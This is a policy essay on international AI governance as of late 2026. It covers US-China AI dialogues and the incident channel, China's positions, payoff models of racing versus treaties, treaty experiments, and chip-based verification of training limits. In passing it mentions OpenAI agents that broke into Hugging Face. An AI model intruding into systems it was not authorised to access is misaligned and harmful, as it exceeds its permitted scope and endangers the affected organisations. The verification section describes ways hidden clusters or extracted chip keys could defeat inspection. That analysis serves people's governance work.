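The largest political change is in Congress, where Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These could reveal more about incidents than companies have chosen to publish. Congress could also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto, and fund verification research. But Senate Democrats would still need many Republican votes to reach the 67 required for a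 treaty, and the Senate can't vote on one unless Trump submits it.

Trump may be more able than a Democratic president to get a treaty approved. If he signed an agreement with Xi and asked Republican senators to support it, enough of them might do so, and Democrats would find it awkward to oppose AI limits they have been demanding. A Democratic president who submitted the same agreement could lose most Republican votes.

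The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest of the domestic proposals. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, in the older sense of the word, and pause advanced AI development. Trump would surely veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. If it became law, it would bind only the United States, but it would reverse the incentives around a treaty, because American companies under a ban would have good reason to want China under one too.

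In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a milder law. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan is for domestic law, but it could matter a good deal for a convention, because the United States would already be doing at home what a treaty on testing asked, as the EU was with the Council of Europe convention. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

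In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a treaty. If governments or companies built the tools anyway, there would be one less reason to refuse a limit, because compliance could be checked. Trump's speech to the UN eight weeks later gave no sign that the letter had influenced him.

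Poll after poll shows that the public favours more regulation of AI, according to Common Dreams, and it seems to favour international agreements too. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found large majorities for a treaty against weapons that fire on people without human control, and for an international agency to regulate large AI projects. But respondents first read a briefing and arguments on both sides, which most voters will not do. People can also support a treaty without letting it affect their vote. AI was newly prominent in the 2026 campaign, but according to the publication Transformer it did not seem to decide many races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

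Industry is less united against international rules than it usually is. Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 for agreements against AI-assisted biological weapons, common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that decisions about AI needed international cooperation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had called such fears overblown, Roytburg reported. Companies that sell chips or have built data centres would lose heavily from a ceiling on training. Kratsios put planned infrastructure spending by the four largest American AI companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026.

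The heads of the leading laboratories also have limited power over a government that buys from them and can punish them. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump named him in a post about the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Executives can offer arguments and accept inspection voluntarily, but they can't sign a convention on the country's behalf.

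An agreement with China to report serious AI incidents is the most likely binding step before 2029. Trump's officials have already discussed it, it would not create a global body, and he could conclude it without a vote in Congress. Because Congress would not have voted on it, the next president could also end it without a vote.

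## What does China want, and what has it agreed with the United States?

American officials reject global governance of AI, while the Chinese government says it wants the UN to lead it. But China has not publicly accepted a binding limit on its frontier AI. If it accepted real UN authority over its own companies, a convention would have half of the frontier support it needs. China's understandings with the United States are also modest. They consist of a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and a principle about military decisions that neither government has put in writing.

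### What Beijing asks for

In October 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles that Chinese officials have repeated since. China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, with a bigger voice for developing countries. It wants developers to share AI on open-source terms and to keep it under human control. It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a phrase aimed at American export controls.

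An action plan followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang opened, according to *World AI Conference Recap* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The 13-point plan is more practical, proposing common methods for testing AI, exchanges of information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Most of the rest is about spreading the technology through infrastructure, data, standards and training. The plan sets no ceiling on any kind of model and creates no body with the power to check what developers are doing.

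The UN suits China because developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, China can veto anything binding in the Security Council, and the richer democracies cannot shut it out as they do in the G7. On 15 September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI (Zhang 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*).

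Beijing has also tried to offer developing countries practical help. At the UN in September 2024, foreign minister Wang Yi announced a plan to help them build AI capacity, AI Safety in China reported. A year later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea, Xi presented the planned Shanghai organisation as a place to work on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

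Open-source models help this campaign because a university in Nairobi can download a Chinese model and run it without permission from Beijing or Washington. They also win users for Chinese companies that have fewer chips than their American rivals. But the policy is hard to reconcile with safety rules, because nobody can recall a published model. Chinese officials know this, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in a framework from China's most influential AI standards body.

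China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, put most of these demands to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly and of forming cliques that push other countries to use their technology, according to dpa-AFX. He called for open-source cooperation and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also wanted technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". That could be a step towards international supervision, but it could equally mean oversight by Chinese regulators under Chinese law, which Chinese companies already face.

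### Safety rules at home

China has shown some concern about the dangers of AI. Its standards body published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer say the second version showed rising worry about open models and about humans losing control of AI. Version 3.0, which came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House, revised the classification of risks and updated the recommended technical and governance measures. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't bind Chinese companies by itself.

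Other parts of the state have moved in the same direction. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a late 2025 white paper was apparently the first directly from the central government to discuss how AI could worsen the risks from chemicals with both civilian and military uses. In September 2026 the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI misuse in biology, and that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was being released in stages.

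Some domestic rules are binding. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. The government designed these rules largely to control content, and they don't limit how powerful a model can be. But they show that Beijing can restrain its AI companies when it wants to, without having to persuade an equivalent of the US Senate. China's difficulty with a treaty would be letting foreigners verify its compliance.

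### How far the support goes

No Chinese official appears to have publicly endorsed a binding limit on training frontier models or international inspection of Chinese laboratories. The nearest precedent is China's position on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it told the UN expert group on those weapons that it supported a legally binding protocol on their use, but it defined them so narrowly that the protocol would have covered few weapons armies want. A weapon would have had to operate without human control throughout its task, kill indiscriminately, learn in ways that exceeded human expectations, and be impossible to switch off once started, so a drone that could be switched off would have fallen outside the protocol. Since then China has kept expressing support for a protocol while abstaining on the General Assembly resolutions on the subject.

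China's official position on slowing down is that it puts "equal emphasis on development and security". Xi said at the White House in September that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but that is compatible with developing it as fast as possible. The same month, the state-run Global Times covered the American debate about a slowdown by quoting Chinese experts who blamed Washington's "race mind-set" and "fearmongering over China".

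China also stayed out of the Finnish-Norwegian call in September for an independent body to supervise frontier AI, and does not seem to have explained why. The most likely reason is that the supervisors would have had to inspect Chinese companies, and China would have been the only frontier state accepting them, since the United States had stayed out as well. China may instead have preferred its own Shanghai organisation, or not have been involved in the drafting. It might also have objected that the call came from outside the UN, though that would have been a weak reason, since Guterres welcomed the call.

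More encouragingly, Chinese and American officials have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, possibly including American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*. A Chinese official or delegation raised the idea first. The talks are preliminary and do not concern AI, and China still refuses to join arms-control negotiations on the same terms as the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. But a government willing to discuss American visits to its nuclear laboratories might one day consider visits to its data centres.

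### Sincere, or free of charge?

One reading is that China sincerely wants international rules. The Communist Party depends on control, so it has good reason to fear a technology that might escape it. Its officials write about loss of control in domestic documents that few people abroad read, where they would have no need to do so for show. The foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, whereas responsibility in Washington is scattered across several agencies. China is also behind, so a limit that held both countries at the same level would appeal to it by stopping the United States from pulling further ahead.

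The other reading is that China supports rules because it expects never to be bound by them. As long as the United States refuses, China can call for a UN institution, win goodwill from developing countries and let the United States take the blame. Its proposals are specific about export controls, which restrict China, but vague about limits on models, which would also restrict it. When others have produced something more definite, China has abstained or stayed away.

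The two readings could both be true. Officials in the arms control department may believe in the dangers while their superiors enjoy the diplomatic advantage, and nobody in Beijing has to settle the matter until the United States makes a serious offer. China's abstentions and absences somewhat support the less generous reading, but they came in years when the United States was also refusing, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if the United States were willing.

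An offer to limit both countries, with inspectors in both, would test whether China is sincere. If China refused, its sincerity would be in serious doubt. China might well ask for chips in return. Asia Times reported in the summer that Chinese commentators agreed that more American curbs would only push their companies towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the removal of export controls is worth less to China each year, and China would concede less to get it.

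### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. Carnegie argues that the United States should again reject any trade of chips for safety promises.

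Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Some of the groundwork came from unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which began in 2019. According to a Brookings (2025) transcript, the participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms. They also identified human control over nuclear launches as a point of agreement. Brookings has an interest in claiming credit, but it is plausible that the talks contributed to the agreement.

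The Lima statement covers less than it seems to. As the Jamestown Foundation points out, a country can use AI to process early-warning data or choose targets while a person still makes the final decision. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would be complying with the statement. It also provides no way to check whether either country is keeping to it. Neither country gave up much by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. Even so, it is the only statement on AI and weapons that the leaders of both countries have endorsed in writing.

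### Beijing and New York, 2026

Official contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years. It resumed when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and the two leaders agreed to a dialogue between their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May in answer to a question, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

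Americans disagreed about what to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that placed some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argued in July that both men were asking too much of the next round of talks, and warned against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

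There were good reasons for modesty. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalled in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts had turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. An op-ed in Chinese state media had just accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

On Sunday 20 September, four days before the White House summit, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent announced the next day that the two sides had "formalized something called the USA-China AI Dialogues" and would meet again in Shenzhen in two months, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. They also wanted an "incident line" for constant communication. After that, he said, they would work out shared protocols for critical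 threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups.

Bessent's list is the most ambitious agenda either government has described in public. But it is one official's account of what would come next, and what the leaders published that week did not include the protocols.

### Two texts from Washington

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints much of it. The Chinese account is a list of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

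| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout, with no agreement on a name |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it, to exchange views on risks and benefits | The two sides agree on its establishment, for the same purpose |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |
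| Arms control | Trump advocated talks among the United States, Russia and China | Not mentioned |

The wording on the dialogue and the channel is so close that the two delegations must have drafted it together, but the two sides differ on the name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, "SI". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and suggested further discussion. The difference matters because the two governments hope to write protocols together. A channel for "SI incidents" might not cover the same things as a channel for "AI incidents", particularly if American officials later decided that "SI" applied only to very advanced systems.

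According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel.

Neither text obliges the two sides to do more than talk and set up a means of talking. The texts contain no promise to report, no limit on any model and no mention of inspection, and neither has the form of a treaty. Still, a shared sentence about risks and another about incidents are progress, since in the 2024 round the two sides could not agree on what they were there to discuss.

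### Does the incident channel work?

American and Chinese officials had discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but by the middle of November it was not operational, and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior people, according to a Reuters report that VOA summarised. Neither government appears to have announced its launch since.

Nobody has publicly explained in detail what the channel between the two governments is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese ministry's network, Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether it was under attack. The American government could have answered only if OpenAI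 had noticed the intrusion and reported it. The channel's usefulness therefore depends on each side's reporting rules for companies.

A hotline also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has argued that the Chinese system discourages junior officers from speaking to Americans until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. An AI incident could be over in minutes. The obvious fix is to agree in advance on a standard first message that a duty officer may send or acknowledge without political approval.

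### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and would share ways of testing advanced systems. People briefed on the preparations expected further talks on misuse.

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

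Even in his spoken account, Bessent gave two versions. He first referred to "any military decisions that SI makes", and then said that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second would allow thousands of such strikes once a general had approved the operation, which is roughly how armies already work. "Involved" is also vague, since it would include a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

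It is also unclear whether Chinese officials would describe the agreement in the same way. It fits what they say elsewhere. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. China's diplomats can easily endorse human control, but its generals could find the principle much harder to apply.

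Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that a lasting American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration therefore presented its most striking agreement with China as having no effect on frontier development.

### What the experts proposed

The unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua continued through the two-year freeze and had reached 14 rounds by mid-2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Shortly before the Washington summit, two participants published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, with Melanie Sisson of Brookings giving an American perspective and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai a Chinese one. The proposals are better read as parallel arguments than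 as a joint plan.

Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim might not be able to tell an accident from an order. Jiang wanted explicit red lines barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was unauthorised or still under investigation.

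These proposals, which the press called "nuclear-style safeguards", borrow from the hotlines and understandings that the Cold War powers used to avoid starting a war by mistake. As Reuters reported them, they include neither inspections nor an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They are easier to accept than a limit on training because neither country would have to slow down or open its laboratories. But without access to each other's laboratories, neither could be sure the other was keeping its word.

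Jiang's most useful suggestion may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He warned that without one, the two countries could use identical language to justify quite different degrees of autonomy. In a separate policy brief, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, he conceded that defining the term would take more research into how armies use AI. That research had not been done when Bessent announced that humans would always be "involved".

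Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. But the idea of keeping nuclear launches under human control also came from these unofficial talks before Biden and Xi adopted it. Trump and Xi both plan to attend the G20 summit near Miami in December 2026, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

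## Why would a state that leads in AI decline to be bound?

The United States is about seven months ahead of China in frontier AI and rejects international control of it, while China says it wants common rules. American officials cite sovereignty, growth and distrust of the UN, but a leading state could refuse without holding any of those views, and a state that is behind could accept even if it didn't much care for rules. Simple arithmetic shows why, and which beliefs would have to change before the leader signed.

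### The race as a bet

Suppose two states must choose between an equal agreement to limit AI and a race. The agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth W, which is more than 1 because the winner would dominate the technology. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both states, such as losing control of an AI system or fighting a war over it. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is a state's chance of winning if it doesn't, racing is worth (1 − d) × p × W to that state. The state should join the agreement if this is less than 1.

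In a simple example, the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race (p = 0.8). The agreement is worth 1, victory is worth 2 (W = 2), and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing. If the chance of catastrophe (d) is 20%, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to the leader, so it races. If the chance is 40%, racing is worth 0.96, so it signs. The two options are equal at d = 0.375. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth at most 0.4 to it, and it signs whatever the chance of catastrophe.

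These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured W or p, but the pattern resembles the positions the two governments have taken. China could favour an agreement because it is further behind, even if it is no more cautious than the United States. Trump's remarks to the UN about winning the race with China, and his dismissal of the existential threat, suggest that he thinks p and W are high and d is close to zero. Someone who holds all three beliefs would be rational to refuse to sign.

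The model probably sets the value of losing too low, since a country that comes second in AI still exists. If losing were worth 0.5, the leader's turning point would rise slightly, to about 0.41. The laggard's choice could change more. Once losing is worth more than 0.75, a laggard that sees no danger of catastrophe would also rather race than sign, because second place is nearly as good as an equal agreement. So the result that the laggard always signs holds only if the laggard fears defeat or catastrophe.

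### A published version of the model

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the same payoffs to study instead whether a state already in an agreement would cheat first. They set W at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, which means neither state gains by cheating unless doing so gives it more than a 74% chance of winning.

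Their value for W is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might value victory at 2 to 10 times as much as the agreement, whereas a state content with its position would put it near 1. For the chance of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because the survey estimates included the possibility that governments would cooperate, and the model requires the risk without cooperation.

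Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about joining than the worked example implies. They conclude that, given plausible values, a state with an 80% chance of winning might still want to sign. That holds for some values, but not for the ones they use elsewhere. With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, racing is worth 1.08 to such a state, slightly more than the 1 it would get from signing. It would sign only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%. They warn that the result is sensitive to W, and that at W = 2 defection becomes very tempting unless the chance of catastrophe is about one in three.

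One of the paper's formulas also needs correcting. The paper gives 1/W as the chance of catastrophe above which cooperation is stable whatever a cheater's odds, where W is the value of victory relative to the agreement, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. The error is easy to miss because the two expressions are equal when W is 2. If victory were worth four times as much as the agreement, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%, not 25%, before a state sure of winning would hold back.

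At the survey figure of a 5% chance of catastrophe, with the same 80% chance of winning and W = 2, racing is worth 1.52, so a leader may be far from signing.

### Paying the leader to stop

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. In the worked example with a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.28 to the leader and 0.32 to the laggard, or 1.6 in total, while the agreement is worth 2. If the terms gave the leader 1.4 and the laggard 0.6, both would do better than by racing. Such a bargain exists whenever (1 − d) × W is less than 2, so at W = 2 even a small danger is enough.

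Concessions to the leader could include a higher limit on its training, better access to the laggard's market, or heavier inspection of the laggard's data centres. But a bargain made while one state is ahead may not last once that state loses its lead. If China caught up under the agreement, it would have little reason to keep making concessions, and American negotiators would know that from the start.

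The demands so far have also come from the wrong side for this kind of deal. At the Geneva talks in 2024, China, which trails in AI, wanted relief from export controls. By this calculation, the United States is the side that needs an inducement, and a deal in which it also gave up its chip advantage would be worth less to it than the equal agreement it already declines.

### What cheating does to the sums

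The calculation so far assumes that the agreement is perfectly reliable. If there is instead a 30% chance that the rival cheats in secret and wins, the agreement is worth only 0.7 to the leader, and the turning point rises from d = 0.375 to d = 0.5625. Better checks that cut the chance of being cheated to 10% would lower the turning point to about 0.44.

Verification therefore matters most when the leader's estimate of the danger is in the middle range. If the leader puts the danger at 50%, it signs only a treaty that it can check. If it puts the danger at 20%, it refuses even that. The laggard would tolerate a much higher risk of being cheated, up to 60%, because racing is worth at most 0.4 to it.

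Some people think the obstacle to a treaty is technical and others think it is political, and each group is right about a different range of d.

### Small treaties and shallow ones

Most states are neither the leader nor the laggard, and economists have a separate explanation for why large groups of states find it hard to restrain themselves. No world government can make a state keep its promises, so a treaty lasts only if its members want to stay in it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) calls such a treaty self-enforcing. Its members do not want to change its obligations, outsiders do not want to change their behaviour, and no state wants to join or leave.

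A made-up case shows how hard that is. Ten countries can each restrain themselves. A country that does so loses 4.5, and every country, including that one, gains 1. If all ten took part, each would gain 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. But a country that left would lose nothing and still gain 9 from the others' restraint, so countries keep leaving until five remain. Those five gain 0.5 each, and none of them leaves, because the other four would no longer find restraint worthwhile and everyone would gain nothing. The treaty is then stable, but it achieves only half of the possible total gain.

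The original result comes from Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which used two models and found that such agreements could do little when many countries share the resource. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes the finding as a choice between modest duties for many countries and strict duties for a few. In later work, Barrett argued that modest duties are often the better choice because they can achieve more if every country accepts them.

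*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that an effective treaty has to win broad participation, make members comply and demand a lot of them, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, fell short on all three. The United States stayed out. Russia joined because its limit was far above what it emitted. Canada joined with a real target, but by 2005 its emissions exceeded that target by 30%.

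Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, objects that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If states can commit to different levels, a treaty can add reluctant members without weakening the commitments of willing ones. An AI convention could put strict duties on states with large computing clusters and light ones on everyone else.

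The result is less discouraging for frontier AI than for the climate, because a treaty with strict limits and few members would be good enough at first if those members were the United States and China. But the small treaties that states can easily form are the ones without those two, such as one among the European states that support oversight of frontier models. A country that abandons an AI limit also not only free-rides on other countries' restraint but may win the AI race.

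### Experiments on where the danger begins

Fear of disaster might hold a treaty together where goodwill could not. Barrett's 2013 paper shows how this can work when everyone knows exactly how much restraint will prevent a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be far worse than the burden of preventing it. No state then wants to cause the catastrophe by doing less than its share. Because that threat takes the place of enforcement, states only have to coordinate. If nobody knows how much restraint is needed, the deterrent mostly disappears.

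Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player had money for 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every member received €0.05 for each chip the group bought. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

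| What the players knew | Groups that surely avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| The group needs 150 chips; the loss is €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The group needs 150 chips; the loss is between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The group needs between 100 and 200 chips; the loss is €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both the threshold and the loss are uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. Disaster was certain in 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, and at least 80% likely in the other four.

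When the group needs exactly 150 chips to avoid disaster and has 150, a player who buys one fewer saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying one fewer raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player about €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have returned, so each player gains about €0.80 by cheating. Talking didn't help. Groups facing the uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others did, but most of their players (82% and 75% in the two versions) then bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

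Barrett and Dannenberg then looked for where cooperation breaks down. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 500 students played the same game with wider or narrower ranges of possible thresholds. In theory, cooperation should break down at a range of 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip.

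| Possible threshold (chips) | Outcome in ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four avoided it for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group cut the risk by 7 percentage points | 18% |

AI looks much more like the last row than the first. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of treaty proposals, discussed below, includes four with strict limits on training, which run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The proposals serve different aims, so not all of that spread reflects disagreement about danger, but nobody knows how large a model must be before a catastrophe becomes possible. For the leading state, one more training run is like one more chip held back, because it brings a definite advantage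 and adds only a little to a risk whose threshold is unknown.

Experts who disagree about d disagree partly about how bad things could get and partly about where the danger starts. The experiments suggest that disagreement about how bad things could get need not stop a treaty, but disagreement about where the danger starts can. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 hardly changed the outcome, which suggests that research on the dangers could improve for years without affecting diplomacy.

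This result is limited evidence about states. The players were students with a few euros at stake, all of them equal, and none could win a race by buying fewer chips, so cooperation was easier for them than it would be for states. But in the theory, the more players stand to lose, the more uncertainty they can face and still cooperate. If disaster had cost each player €150 instead of €15, the line between cooperation and failure would have been at about 158 chips, and the theory would have predicted cooperation even for the widest range. A government that truly expected extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. However, Barrett's theory also requires that everyone know some level of restraint that is certainly safe, and nobody has agreed on one for AI.

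Groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm, according to a review of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Some experiments find that groups do better when they know the probabilities, while others find no significant difference, as *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports.

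### What inspectors could detect in 2026

If a leading state is reluctant to sign a treaty because it fears being cheated, better verification would make it more willing. Most verification proposals rely on chips, because training a frontier model takes many of them and few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing ones, and making sure that chips in monitored buildings are not used for anything forbidden. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail.

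Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this at once if they let the inspectors in. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it signals, because the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. This works only if nobody extracts the chip's secret key, since anyone who had the key could fake the location.

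Enforcing export controls on AI chips may provide practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assigns medium confidence to video inspections of data centres and high confidence to an untried method in which buyers must return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A buyer who had passed the chips on to a smuggler could not return them.

A count of AI chips includes only the ones somebody knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

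Satellites are good at finding large hidden data centres but often miss small ones. In one test, an image classifier caught every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description with the time each cluster would need to reach two proposed training limits if it ran at its theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second per chip. Real training runs take two or three times longer.

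| Cluster (Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent) | Seen from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too big for the building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 317 years |

So satellites could police a limit of 10^27 fairly well but a limit of 10^24 hardly at all. The people who fear AI most prefer the stricter limit, which a cheat could break with equipment the size of a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors also could not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state took trouble to hide them. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters.

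An inspector in a data centre can see that the chips are running, but not what they are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Software that reads power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise the work.

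Scher and Thiergart prefer the blunter approach of limiting how much data can pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Such a group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not need to read any code. However, developers are learning to train models across slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet links. These models are small by frontier standards, but the trend makes inspection harder.

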